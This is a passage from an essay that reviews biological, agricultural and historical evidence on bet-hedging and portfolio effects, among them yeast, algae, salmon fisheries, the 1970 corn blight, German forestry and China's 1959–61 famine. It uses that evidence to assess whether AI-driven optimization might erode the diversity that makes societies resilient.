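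This is good evidence that the forms differ in fitness (grade 4). The study also provides some evidence of a genetic mechanism (grade 3), because deleting either of two genes more than quadrupled the share of slow colonies and deleting either of two others more than halved it. But Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the mixture is an adaptation. Cells rich in Tsl1 tend to be old, and old cells may make protective proteins to deal with accumulated damage, with heat tolerance as a side effect. Whether the mixture is an adaptation matters less for the argument about AI than for the evolutionary history, since a by-product can protect a population as well as an adaptation.

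Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bet hedging in a unicellular microalga*, studied the freshwater alga *Haematococcus pluvialis*, whose clones contain both swimming cells, which multiply quickly, and thick-walled cells that don't swim. A culture started with only swimmers was almost 10% non-swimmers by the third day, when nutrients were still plentiful, so hardship probably did not cause the first switches. They then compared pure cultures with cultures that mixed the two forms in known proportions, in good conditions, in salty water and in hydrogen peroxide.

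| Culture at the start | Cells after 11 good days (all non-swimming = 1) | Survival after 10 days of salt | Survival after 10 days of peroxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All swimming | 7.9 | 9.7% | 2% |
| 80% swimming | 5.1 | 18.7% | 6% |
| 20% swimming | 2.0 | 22% | 14.3% |
| All non-swimming | 1.0 | 48.1% | 36% |

The mixed cultures fall between the pure ones in every column. Tang and colleagues treat this narrower spread as support for bet-hedging, but a mix of a fast form and a tough form would normally fall in between even if hedging were not worthwhile. They did not run the real test, which is to measure growth over a sequence of good and bad periods.

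Their figures allow a rough calculation if we assume that every period is either good or salty and that each culture starts every period with its original mixture. The culture with 80% swimmers has the highest geometric mean of the four when salty periods make up about 40% to 63% of the total. If they are less common, the all-swimming culture does better. For peroxide, which is deadlier, the range is about 28% to 48%. Shocks of this severity would have to be frequent to justify keeping a fifth of the cells in the slow form, because a few swimmers survive even the bad periods. Rarer shocks might justify a smaller reserve, and a shock that killed every swimmer would justify some reserve however rare it was.

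In *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025) kept nine populations of fruit flies for 11 generations. Three lived at a constant 27 °C and three on a regular daily cycle between 21 and 33 °C. The other three had the same temperatures as the daily cycle, but in an order the researchers reshuffled every Monday. The researchers tested some flies directly and others after two generations at 27 °C, which removes the effects of the parents' surroundings and leaves the genetic changes.

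After those two generations, flies from the regular cycle had evolved longer lives. After ten generations of selection, their risk of dying in the fitted model was about a quarter lower than that of flies from constant temperatures. Flies from the random regime lived no longer than those from constant temperatures and laid about 25% fewer eggs. When the researchers tested flies directly, those from the random regime died sooner than those from constant temperatures.

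Vinton and colleagues suggest conservative bet-hedging as one possible reason for the smaller number of eggs. A hedge would trade fewer eggs for steadier success between generations, but they did not measure whether success was steadier. Their design was also unlikely to favor hedging, because the temperature changed 112 times in each two-week generation, so every generation experienced the whole range. A simpler explanation is that random temperatures are hard to adapt to. That counts against the hope, sometimes attached to anti-fragility, that living through disorder is enough to make a population robust.

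### Wild populations

The strongest field evidence comes from the kind of plant with which the theory began. Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, used 30 years of records on ten species of annual plants. Their model adds crowding to Cohen's. If n is the density of seeds in the soil and g the fraction that germinates, the seed population changes each year by the factor

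f = gKs₁/(1 + agn) + (1 − g)s₂

Here K is the number of seeds a plant would produce without competitors, a is the strength of competition, and s₁ and s₂ are the survival rates of new and dormant seeds. To find K, Cuello and colleagues first used rainfall to estimate the chance that a plant would produce any seeds, and then estimated how many it would produce if it did. They calculated the evolutionarily stable germination fraction for each species, meaning that a rare variant with a different fraction could not displace a population that has it.

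The predictions explained 69% of the variance in the germination fractions observed in the ten species. As Cohen's theory implies, species whose dormant seeds survive well germinate less. Yearly seed survival ranged from 27% to 83% across species. Species that benefit most from wet years also germinate less, and species that can still reproduce in dry years germinate more.

This is partial evidence at grade 6, which very few studies reach. The match is imperfect because fewer seeds usually germinated than the model predicted, which left more in reserve. The model may omit some risks other than drought, or 30 years may be too short to include the worst droughts. Nobody has shown that the second explanation is right, but if it is, the plants' inherited behavior reflects a longer record than the scientists had, and a planner who imposed the calculated optimum would leave too small a reserve.

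Because all ten species share one desert, comparing them can show whether hedging depends on what each species stands to lose, but not whether less predictable places produce more hedging. Researchers have to compare populations from different climates to test that. Krams and colleagues caught fruit flies in Finland and Kenya, raised their offspring in identical conditions, and gave each one 40 choices between a lit passage and a dark one. Kenyan flies chose the light 80% of the time and Finnish flies 68%. The Finnish flies also differed more from one another, with a spread about 1.65 times what chance alone would produce, compared with 1.30 times for the Kenyan flies.

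Krams and colleagues also identified a likely mechanism: serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. A drug that blocks serotonin production made Kenyan flies more variable, and feeding Finnish flies a substance that the body converts into serotonin made them less variable. The researchers place their evidence in the first three of Simons's grades. That seems fair for the mechanism but generous for the link to climate, because two countries provide only one comparison, and Finland differs from Kenya in day length, food and much else. The tested flies were also the offspring of wild-caught parents, and in Vinton and colleagues' experiment, the results changed considerably once the flies had spent two generations in common conditions.

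Rowiński, Sowersby and colleagues (2021), in *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability*, compared more climates and did not find the expected pattern. Annual killifish live in pools that dry out, and only their eggs survive, buried in the soil. An egg that is ready too early may hatch in a pool that soon dries up again, so a mother could hedge by producing eggs that develop at different speeds. The researchers incubated eggs of seven species from Africa and the Americas at three temperatures and recorded how long each embryo took to develop pigmented eyes, which happens after the main dormant stage. The species differed substantially in both the average and the spread of this time, but the spread had no clear relationship with year-to-year variation in early rainy-season rainfall in each species' home range.

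Killifish are a fair test, since their pools are unpredictable and the species represent five separate origins of this way of life. The result therefore counts against the simple claim that unpredictable surroundings produce more variable offspring, though how strongly is harder to judge. The standard deviation of rainfall was between 27% and 78% of the mean for six of the species and 258% for the seventh, so any trend across the species would depend heavily on one species. Only 614 of 2,567 eggs survived long enough to measure. The eggs also developed in liquid at steady temperatures, whereas wild eggs lie in drying soil. Rowiński and colleagues suggest that natural conditions other than rainfall may explain the differences between species.

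One form of bet-hedging can also replace another. In *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments*, ten Brink, Gremer and Kokko (2020) use a model to show that plants which spread germination over several years have less reason to spread it within a season. A less predictable environment can therefore favor less variation in within-season timing. Killifish might similarly hedge through the share of eggs that become dormant, and vary little in how long development takes. This explanation is plausible, but similar reasoning could be used to explain away almost any null result. A better test would measure several traits at once in many more species.

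### Protection against new shocks

Simons's grades concern adaptation to hazards that a lineage has met many times, whereas the argument about AI mostly concerns unforeseen ones.

The carrot cyst nematode, a tiny worm that attacks carrot roots, has an old hedge that would probably help against a new hazard. Its eggs can wait in the soil for more than ten years inside a cyst, the hardened body of their dead mother, and many hatch only when they detect chemicals from carrot roots. Hatching is still risky then, because the plant has to live for another four or five weeks while the worms mature. In *Empirical Evidence of a Bet‐Hedging Strategy in the Carrot Cyst Nematode*, Fournet, Fouville and colleagues (2025) exposed cysts to liquid from carrot roots for 30 days, stored them in the cold for four months, and then exposed them again. In cysts from that year's crop, 20% of the young worms hatched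 the first time and 60% the second. In cysts a year older, 73% hatched the first time and 22% the second.

Hatching late seems to reduce reproduction a little. When the researchers put 200 worms on each of about 60 plants, early hatchers produced an average of 61 new cysts per plant and late hatchers produced 50. The study offers two pieces of evidence for bet-hedging: a candidate trait (grade 1) and a difference in reproduction (part of grade 4). It includes only one field population for each age of cyst and doesn't follow any of them through good and bad years. Some of the eggs that failed to hatch the first time may have been immature.

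Fournet and colleagues are interested in a method of pest control that would make the worms hatch when no carrots are growing, so that they starve. The worms are unlikely to have evolved to resist such a treatment, but the delayed eggs would make it less effective, which shows that variety can also protect organisms people want to get rid of. If the laboratory rates held in a field, one treatment would leave 80% of the worms in young cysts and 27% of those in older ones unhatched. A second treatment would leave about 20% and 5%.

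In most of these cases the survivors are slow or dormant, as with the ungerminated seeds, the unhatched worms, the slow yeast and the thick-walled algae. Levy and colleagues describe the same pattern in *E. coli*. A lethal dose of the antibiotic ampicillin kills most cells quickly, but a few slow-growing ones survive and later restart the population. Slow growth may be a general defense against heat, poison and drought, which would make it more like a cash reserve or an empty hospital ward than a variety of methods. A reader could accept all of this evidence and conclude that society needs spare capacity, but not that its banks or hospitals should work differently from one another.

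Experiments with eelgrass, a flowering plant that forms underwater meadows, test the effects of genetic variety more directly. Eelgrass spreads by cloning itself, so researchers can plant plots that contain a single genotype or several. In *Genetic diversity enhances the resistance of a seagrass ecosystem to disturbance*, Hughes and Stachowicz (2004) planted plots in California with one to eight genotypes, which geese then grazed. Plots with more genotypes returned to nearly their former density sooner because they had lost less to the grazing, not because they regrew faster.

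Before the geese came, diversity had made no detectable difference to how the plots functioned, so a manager who compared them in ordinary conditions would have found no reason to plant eight genotypes. If eight had been even slightly more expensive, planting one would have looked better by that comparison. Diversity seems to have had no disadvantage here, so this was not bet-hedging in the strict sense.

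*Ecosystem recovery after climatic extremes enhanced by genotypic diversity* (Reusch and colleagues, 2005) describes a similar experiment in the Baltic Sea, which was under way when the European heat wave of 2003 brought the water close to lethal temperatures. Plots with more genotypes ended up with more shoots, more plant mass and more small animals. Because the researchers had not arranged the heat, this is about as close as an experiment can come to testing an unforeseen shock.

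Reusch and colleagues found that no single hardy genotype accounted for the advantage, and that the genotypes did better together than their separate performances would predict. This differs from the usual explanation for such a result, which is that a larger collection is more likely to include one tough variant. If variety protects because genotypes do better together, keeping only the toughest one would lose the benefit, and so would keeping them in separate places. Applied to society, this would mean that different institutions have to work alongside one another to gain from their differences.

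Both experiments involved a single species, eelgrass, and show that existing genetic variety can limit damage from a severe shock, which is the second step of the argument about AI. Eelgrass has faced grazing and warm water before, although the heat was extreme, so the experiments are weaker evidence about entirely new shocks, such as an unprecedented disease, to which every genotype might be equally vulnerable.

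### How populations lose variety

The third step of the argument is that optimization removes variety. An experiment with two species of bacteria shows this happening without any planner. Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues alternated the food supply of *Acinetobacter johnsonii* and *Pseudomonas putida*, as described in *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* (Nguyen, Lara-Gutiérrez and Stocker, 2020). On one food, *Acinetobacter* releases a waste product that *Pseudomonas* eats. On the other, the two compete and *Pseudomonas* wins. When the food changed every one to three days, both species survived the six-day experiment. When it changed every four or five days, *Acinetobacter* died out before its better food returned.

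In a longer experiment where the food changed daily, however, *Acinetobacter* numbers looked stable for 12 days, then fell rapidly, and the species was extinct a week later. Within 100 generations, *Pseudomonas* had acquired mutations that let it grow faster and reach higher numbers, while *Acinetobacter* had not adapted. Both species could persist in a constant environment.

One competitor's improvement had probably eliminated the other, and a count of species would have given no warning until shortly before the collapse. Counting only firms might likewise give little warning that AI was eroding an industry's variety. The experiment also shows that changing conditions don't reliably preserve variety. They did so for a few days, until one species had time to adapt.

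### What the designs cannot show about institutions

Most of these studies define success by how a lineage or population does, regardless of how many individuals die. When Tang and colleagues put their mostly swimming mixture in salt water, it did almost twice as well as the pure swimmers, even though 81% of its cells died. A health system that survived while most of its patients died would have failed them. Biology can show that a mixture persists, but it has no bearing on who should be in the part that dies.

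Institutions can also copy one another. A hospital can adopt another hospital's treatment within days, whereas an eelgrass plant cannot take on a hardier neighbor's genes during a heat wave. A society may therefore need only one working alternative that others can learn about, while a plant population would need many survivors. But copying can also destroy variety much faster than selection, because a whole industry can change its methods without any firm going out of business. None of these experiments includes copying, so variety could be more or less valuable to people than their results suggest.

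The shocks in these studies also came from outside the population. Geese, heat and salt would have struck whether or not the population was uniform. A bank run or a price crash, however, can start because many institutions hold the same assets and sell at once, so uniformity helps cause the shock and worsens the damage. The studies of living populations provide no estimate of that effect, which may be one of the larger dangers of relying on similar AI models.

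Finally, the experiments varied the mixture, the temperature or the food, but none varied who made the decisions or how quickly. Their results are therefore evidence about whether variety protects populations, but they provide little evidence about whether slowing AI or dispersing control over it would preserve variety. The diversity in the eelgrass plots was itself centrally planned, since the researchers decided which genotypes to plant and where.

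## Observations of crops and fisheries managed for yield

Farmers, hatchery managers and dam operators also change how varied a population is, usually as a side effect of pursuing goals such as cheap seed, irrigation water or a bigger catch. Their records are closer to the argument about AI than an eelgrass plot is, because people were optimizing a living system and losing variety in the process. But nobody controlled the conditions, and the loss of variety often came with other changes that could explain the damage.

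### Salmon in Bristol Bay

Every year sockeye salmon return from the Pacific to the rivers and lakes around Bristol Bay in Alaska, and fishing crews catch about 25 million of them. Each fish spawns where it hatched, so the bay's sockeye form several hundred separate populations adapted to their own waters. Scientific American's *Taking Stock in Diversity* describes some of the differences. Males that spawn in deep lakes grow tall humps, which attract females. Males that spawn in shallow streams are slim, because a hump would stick out of the water and make them easy prey for bears. Some young fish spend one year in fresh water and others two. Conditions that ruin one population may therefore suit another.

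In 2010 the ecologist Daniel Schindler and his colleagues estimated how much this variety steadies the fishery, using about 50 years of records to compare the bay's real salmon fishery with a hypothetical uniform one. The usual measure of variability is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. A uniform fishery should vary about as much as a single population does, because it would have nothing to offset its bad years. Carlson and Satterthwaite (2011), in *Weakened portfolio effect in a collapsed salmon population complex*, report that Schindler's team found the total to be 41% to 77% steadier than the individual stocks. According to Griffiths, Schindler and colleagues (2014), in *Performance of salmon fishery portfolios across western North America*, total returns would vary more than twice as much without the diversity.

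The estimated effect on closures is larger. Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks* reports that in a uniform fishery, salmon numbers might fall low enough every two or three years for managers to ban fishing for the season. In the real, diverse fishery, the researchers expect a closure only once every 20 or 30 years. Closures happen only in very poor years, which can quickly become rare as variability falls.

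Under the variance formula, combining four independent populations of equal size halves the variability of the total. Several hundred real populations, which differ in size and share an ocean, reduce it about as much as four or five independent, equal ones would. Carlson and Satterthwaite also point out that some steadying is statistically certain. The figures are therefore not evidence that the salmon evolved to hedge, though fishing crews benefit whether or not they did. The closure estimate also depends on 50 years being representative, which they may not be. *Salmon runs boom, go bust over centuries* (University of Washington, 2013) describes traces of salmon in lake sediments, which indicate that runs sometimes fell as far before commercial fishing as they have since.

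The history of the Kvichak River resembles the calculation. For most of the twentieth century it was the largest sockeye river in the world, so a manager who concentrated on the best river would have chosen it. Its run then dwindled to almost nothing, and managers closed its fisheries for ten years. Schindler told The Narwhal that neither the habitat nor the fishing had changed. Runs in other rivers surged over the same period, and the region's fishery did not collapse.

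Greene, Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Improved viability of populations with diverse life history portfolios*, compared nine Bristol Bay populations by how much their fish varied in the time they spent in fresh water and at sea. The more varied populations produced fewer offspring per spawner over one or two generations but more over longer periods. This fits the trade-off that defines bet-hedging, though a correlation across nine populations is only a hint of it. A manager who judged these populations by their latest generation would have favored the ones that produced less over longer periods.

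### California's dams and hatcheries

California's Central Valley is the only part of the Chinook salmon's range with four separate spawning runs. Dams on nearly all its major rivers cut many fish off from their breeding grounds, and the winter run is now endangered and the spring run threatened. Five hatcheries, meant to make up for the lost habitat, breed fish for the fall run. So many fish have moved between rivers that geneticists can no longer tell the fall-run populations apart. By one 2007 estimate, over 90% of the salmon caught at sea came from hatcheries. Steve Lindley, a federal ecologist quoted by InvestigateWest, called hatcheries "the quick technological fix" and said they were not working.

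Carlson and Satterthwaite measured the portfolio effect in nine of the valley's rivers from 1957 to 2008. In the first 25 years, pooling the five rivers of the Sacramento basin reduced the coefficient of variation by 46% compared with the average single river. In the last 25 years the reduction was only 28%, mainly because the average correlation between the rivers rose from 0.23 to 0.39. The portfolio effect did not weaken in the four rivers of the San Joaquin basin, but those rivers did almost nothing to steady the valley's total because their runs were too small. About ten times as many fish return to the Sacramento basin. In 2008 managers closed the fishery for the first time in its 157 years.

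Other rivers show a similar pattern. *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon* (Moore, McClure and colleagues, 2010) reports that more than 90% of the Chinook populations in the Snake River basin, in the northwestern United States, came to rise and fall more closely together over 40 years. Hatchery output grew over the same period. Bristol Bay's sockeye, with no dams and few hatchery fish, showed no such trend. Griffiths and colleagues found that Chinook returns were about two and a half times as reliable in the far north as farther south. Dams are more common in the south, but southern salmon also live nearer the warm edge of their range, so the effects of dams and latitude are hard to separate.

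Variety within a single river can steady salmon numbers much less. Sturrock, Carlson and colleagues (2019), in *Unnatural selection of salmon life histories in a modified riverscape*, studied the Stanislaus, one of the San Joaquin rivers. Some of its young salmon leave small and early, some large and late, and others in between. The researchers trapped young fish on their way out and later examined the ear stones of returning adults, whose chemistry shows where a fish grew up and how big it was when it left. Over seven year-classes, early and late migrants together supplied 48% of the adults but lowered the coefficient of variation of the total by only about 4%, to 1.06 from the 1.10 it would have been without them.

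Variety was therefore valuable in the Stanislaus mainly because it produced more fish. Steadiness alone would also be a poor target, because if only the late migrants had survived, the run would have been 17% steadier but 70% smaller.

Dam management may explain part of the weak effect. Operators release extra water in spring to help young salmon downstream, which favors intermediate migrants, most of which leave in April. Early migrants have lost nearly all the floodplains and wetlands where they used to grow, and late migrants meet dangerously warm water. Intermediate migrants survived best in both wet and dry years, although ecologists would expect different types to succeed in different years. An optimizer trained on these records would adjust the dams to favor them even more, even though the records partly reflect how people had already managed the river. Sturrock and colleagues warn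 that favoring any single type could make the population less stable and less adaptable.

Managers closed California's commercial salmon fishery again from 2023 to 2025. California Ocean Protection Council's *After Years of Closures, California's Salmon Season Returns* (2026) attributes the closures mainly to drought, wildfires and lost river habitat. The fishery reopened with limits in 2026, after wet winters and the removal of four dams on the Klamath River. *Commercial salmon fishing to open in California for the first time* (Austin, 2026) reports that many in the industry also blame rules that diverted more river water to farms. A more varied stock might have survived the drought better, but dams both reduced the variety and worsened the rivers, so these events can't show how much of the damage was due to uniformity.

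### The corn blight of 1970

Corn is a clearer case because researchers identified the exact trait that made the crop vulnerable. Hybrid seed comes from crossing two inbred lines, and the line that bears the seed must not pollinate itself. Seed companies used to pay workers to pull off its pollen-bearing tassels by hand. Then breeders found corn that produced no pollen because of genes in its cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, which a plant inherits from its mother. This Texas male-sterile cytoplasm made most of the hand labor unnecessary. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* dates its discovery to the 1940s and its spread through breeding lines to the 1960s. By 1970, up to 90% of American corn had it, according to Sidik's *Next pandemic could strike crops, not people*.

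Competing companies made the same choice without a central planner because it saved each of them money, much as separate firms might all choose the same algorithm. The uniformity was hard to see because companies sold many hybrids under many names, bred from many inbred lines, and the hybrids' nuclear genes varied. But the hybrids shared one crucial part, like the two hundred tutoring apps that run on one language model. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* quotes a critic, Mooney, who complained in 1979 that the brand names had disguised how alike the seeds were.

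There had been warnings. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) reports that a damaging new strain of the blight fungus appeared in the Philippines in 1961 and reached the Corn Belt in 1969. *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025) recounts that plant scientists in Wisconsin noticed a different disease, yellow leaf blight, badly damaging plants with the Texas cytoplasm while sparing others. They planted two inbreds genetically identical except for the cytoplasm, and only the one with the Texas type was susceptible. Don Duvick, chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer, later said in Minnesota Public Radio's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders had not known the cytoplasm carried a susceptibility to southern corn leaf blight.

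The spring of 1970 was unusually warm and wet, which suits the fungus. The disease struck the South first, then moved through Tennessee and Kentucky into Illinois, Missouri and Iowa. Bruns puts the loss at 15% of the national crop, worth $1 billion at the time. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts it at about 16%, or roughly $8 billion in today's dollars.

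Recovery was fast. By late summer, plant pathologists had identified the cause and a potential solution, going back to seed with other cytoplasm. Seed companies had to remove tassels by hand again. The replacement hybrids resisted the disease, but North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* notes that they did not perform as well as the old ones. The pathologist Jerald Pataky says that two years later, after one cycle of seed production, the solution was in place and the average US corn yield was 10% higher than ever before.

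This was possible because breeders still had corn without the Texas cytoplasm and the older method of making seed had survived. A small stock of that corn was enough, since seed companies could multiply it in a season or two. A small reserve can therefore end a crisis even when, like the San Joaquin's salmon, it is too small to steady the total beforehand.

People still disagree about who deserves blame for the epidemic and credit for ending it. The 2024 reappraisal treats it as an unlucky consequence of a useful technology, rather than a gross error by breeders, and praises public research for ending it. The sociologist Jack Kloppenburg argued that public research had helped to endanger the harvest by becoming subordinate to private companies. The reappraisal makes a persuasive case that breeders did not knowingly endanger the crop, but they did expose nearly every field to the same untested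 risk. A company that had used the cytoplasm in only half its seed would have lost less, even if it had not foreseen the disease.

### Ireland's potatoes

CPIF's *The next pandemic could strike crops, not people* says that the 1970 blight destroyed more calories than Ireland's potato blight did in the 1840s. The United States had no famine, so the size of a crop loss doesn't determine how many people die.

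In *Never Bet It All*, a popular essay on bet-hedging, McInerney separates the failure of the Irish potato crop from the deaths that followed. When a water mold arrived in 1845, the fields were planted with one high-yielding potato variety that had no resistance to it. The crop failed almost everywhere, and it failed again in the next three years because farmers had no resistant variety to turn to. Varied potatoes would have made the harvest safer. About a million people died, and McInerney blames the government in London. Grain, butter and beef continued to leave the country, and people who wanted relief had to give up all but a quarter-acre of their land, which led to mass evictions. His claim that Ireland still grew enough food for everyone is disputed, but even if it is wrong, the government could have saved many lives by buying food abroad or giving relief on easier terms.

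### Yield against stability

Defenders of uniform crops make a strong case that high-yielding uniform varieties have fed far more people than mixed fields could have, and that pesticides, plant breeding and stored seed can protect a crop without diversity in the field. They see the 1970 blight as a small interruption in a long rise in yields. Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Blight is right* (2012) defends the importance of the blight but accepts that yields fell more sharply in some other years.

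A rough calculation supports part of the reply. Suppose a uniform crop loses 16% of its yield once every 25 years and has no other losses. The average loss is then 0.64% of a harvest per year, so uniformity produces more on average if it raises ordinary yields by more than about that much. The arithmetic mean is a fair guide here because a bad corn harvest does little to shrink the next one. But the 25-year interval is invented, and no one knows the real one. When the Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog asked Darrel Good, a University of Illinois professor who studies corn yields, about the 1970 loss, he attributed it to the blight but added, "These rare events are not captured in our models." The fungus could also have destroyed far more than 16%, since nearly the whole crop was susceptible. If half the harvest were lost every 25 years, uniformity would have to raise ordinary yields by about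 2% to make up for it. Even then, the average would not reflect the harm to people who can't wait for a better year.

The high yields also did not depend on the uniformity that caused the epidemic. American corn yields set a record two years after the blight, when growers had largely given up the Texas cytoplasm, whose main benefit had been cheaper seed. Total yields are evidence for uniformity only if the particular uniform trait produced them, and in this case most of the gain evidently came from elsewhere.

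Breeding and pesticides only partly replace genetic diversity. *Genetic Diversity, Conservation, and Utilization of Plant Genetic Resources* explains that resistance based on one or a few genes can fail when the pathogen evolves, leaving a whole variety susceptible at once. Breeding for resistance can even create a weakness. Oat breeders introduced the gene *Pc-2* because it protected against a rust disease, but it also made the plants susceptible to another fungus, which caused the Victoria blight epidemic less than 30 years later. *Population structure and mixed reproductive strategies in Bipolaris maydis* cites continuing losses of 10% to 50% from southern corn leaf blight in Fujian, a warm and wet province of China, despite fungicides and resistant varieties.

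Stored variety is a better substitute, on certain conditions. *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve*, a survey with 101 responses, distinguishes the variety that farmers plant from the variety that breeders keep in reserve. After the 1970 blight, a national committee had recommended more of both. A reserve can't prevent the first bad harvest, but it can prevent a second if it contains something the new disease doesn't attack, somebody identifies the problem quickly, and growers can multiply the replacement before they run out of food. American corn met all three conditions in 1970, while Irish potatoes did not meet the first.

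Vargas, Restrepo and Diaz (2022), in *The portfolio effect in a small-scale fishery*, analyzed 17 years of catches in a Colombian lagoon where villagers use cast nets that take many species. Different species do well as the water becomes saltier or fresher, and their prices also move separately. From the study's figures, income per trip varied only about 31% as much as it would have if income from every species had risen and fallen together. Total income varied about 61% as much, because a change in the number of trips affects the catch of every species at once. People's decisions about how often to fish can therefore undo some of the protection that natural variety gives them.

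The study did not compare these villagers with others who specialized in the most valuable species, so it can't show how much value, if any, they gave up for steadiness. *Seasonal asynchrony and harvest diversification contribute to demersal finfish fisheries stability*, a study of the Chesapeake Bay in the eastern United States, found no relationship between value and steadiness in either of the two states it covered. It also found that harvests had become less stable in recent years even though the mix of species had become more even, because the most abundant fish had declined and crews were fishing less.

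Steadier harvests therefore don't always mean lower yields, and any loss has to be measured case by case. Where a varied system does yield less, keeping alternatives in reserve may be cheaper protection, but someone has to maintain them through years when they seem useless. Seed companies in 1970 could return to the old method because they still had the seed and could hire people to pull tassels.

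## Historical evidence from centrally directed economies and policies

American corn became uniform in the 1960s without anyone directing it. Cases in which a government chose one method for a whole region or country are closer to the central optimizer in the argument about AI. The classic objection to central direction, however, is more about knowledge than variety.

### Hayek's argument about knowledge

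In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) argued that no one mind has all the facts about resources, techniques and wants that would make planning an economy a matter of pure logic. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as a manager's knowledge that a machine is standing idle or a shipper's knowledge that a steamer is about to leave half empty. Officials cannot gather such knowledge as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and because the knowledge soon goes out of date. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide, and that he can learn what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and users everywhere economize on tin, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

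Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, restates the argument as a set of conditions and makes explicit that much local knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't put it into general rules. A planner therefore can't collect it with a questionnaire.

Hayek asked whether an economy uses what its members already know, while the resilience argument is about events that none of them foresee. A planner who knew everything about today's farms could still plant only the crop that does best today and lose it to a new disease. Companies in a market can make the same mistake, as the seed companies did by relying on the Texas cytoplasm.

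Hayek attributed the steady flow of goods to constant adjustment, with "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver". He denied that anything like the portfolio effect was responsible, because he thought an economy has too few parts for chance to even things out. But if a planner, or an AI system that manages purchasing, has already dropped B as the more expensive supplier, no one can step in. Adjustment therefore depends on keeping alternative suppliers, and here Hayek's argument and the bet-hedging argument support each other.

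### Scientific forestry in Germany

The political scientist James Scott opens *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with the forests of Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Wood was growing scarce, and officials wanted to know how much timber and revenue each forest would yield. In one early method, a line of men walked through a plot carrying nails in several colors, one color for each size of tree, and hammered the matching nail into every trunk. Each man started with a known number of nails, so the foresters could calculate how many trees of each size there were from the nails left over. They then used tables based on a standard tree to convert the count into a volume of wood.

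The tables left out nearly everything else people took from a forest, including grazing, fruit, kindling, resin and medicinal plants. Over time foresters remade the forests to suit the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. They favored Norway spruce because it grew fast and sold well.

Villagers immediately lost their other uses of the forest, but the first planting produced excellent timber. Spruce takes about 80 years to mature, so the problem became clear only when the second planting grew badly, roughly a century after the change began. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who put the loss at 20% to 30% of production over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first planting had benefited from soil that the old mixed forest had built up, and spruce alone did not maintain it. Stands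 of one age and species were also more vulnerable to storms and specialized insects. Foresters later tried to replace some of what they had removed by adding nesting boxes and ant colonies.

Only part of this story concerns resilience. A mixed forest would probably have withstood shocks such as storms and insects better, but the spruce itself slowly exhausted the soil, and an optimizer with a longer horizon and a broader measure would have counted that loss. Plochmann's figure also doesn't establish that spruce was a bad choice for timber. If pure spruce began with a large enough lead, it could lose a quarter of its yield and still produce more wood than a mixed forest, and Scott doesn't compare the two yields.

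The delay matters more for the argument about AI. Corn breeders learned of their mistake within a season and replaced the seed in about two years. Foresters checking their records would have thought they were right for most of a century, and replacing a failed forest takes another lifetime.

### China's famine of 1959 to 1961

Estimates of the deaths in China's Great Famine range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) argue in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* that a general food shortage can't explain the famine. Grain production per person fell by about 15% in 1959, and the government took an unusually large share of what remained. But the countryside still kept an average of 2,329 calories per person per day, nearly three times the 804 they estimate people needed to stay alive. Death rates were also higher in provinces that grew more grain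 per person, the reverse of what one would expect.

Their explanation is the way the government collected grain. It set each region's quota at the start of the year, using verified harvests usually at least two years old, and took a larger share from productive regions. Officials then collected the quota regardless of that year's harvest.

Meng and colleagues illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of grain. Four years in five are normal, and in the fifth every harvest is 20% smaller. The government sets fixed quotas that would give all three places the same amount on average. The table gives the rounded results in tons.

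| Place | Normal harvest | Poor harvest | Fixed quota | Left in a normal year | Left in a poor year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 250 | 200 | 106 | 144 | 94 |
| Region B | 170 | 136 | 29 | 141 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 0 | receives 134 | 134 | 134 |

In a poor year Region A starves although it grew the most, because a 20% fall takes more tons from a large harvest than from a small one. The country has 336 tons, so if the government had adjusted the quotas after the harvest, it could have left 112 tons in each place and no one would have starved.

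To estimate how much this mattered, Meng and colleagues projected the harvest the government would have expected in each of 19 provinces from 1954 to 1964. They then compared death rates with the gap between expected and actual production. With no gap, their model predicts about 10.3 deaths per thousand people, close to the rate just before the famine. The gaps that occurred account for 32% to 43% of the famine's deaths, depending on what else the model controls for.

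They describe this calculation as crude, and it includes deaths caused by late relief. But the pattern across provinces is strong evidence for the mechanism. All the provinces were under the same dictatorship, and the more productive ones had, if anything, pursued the radical policies of the Great Leap Forward less zealously. Political fervor therefore can't easily explain why people in productive provinces died at higher rates, though it may well explain many of the remaining deaths.

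The famine also reflected a loss of variety, more in people's ways of coping than in their crops. The government had banned private grain stores and private trade, replaced home cooking with communal kitchens and stopped peasants from leaving. The options it removed had each given families some protection that did not depend on a decision in Beijing. When officials relented in 1960, households cooked for themselves again, planted strips of sweet potatoes and bought food on a black market that the authorities sometimes ignored. This helped people survive until the next harvest.

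China's government stored grain every year as a hedge against natural disasters, but the reserve could protect people only if the leaders who controlled it admitted that it was needed. The defense minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of famine in July 1959, and other leaders did not believe him. They did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. The government ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside, which drew its reserves down by 30 million tons. At the study's conversion rates, that is enough to feed almost 160 million people for a year at a level that allows heavy labor.

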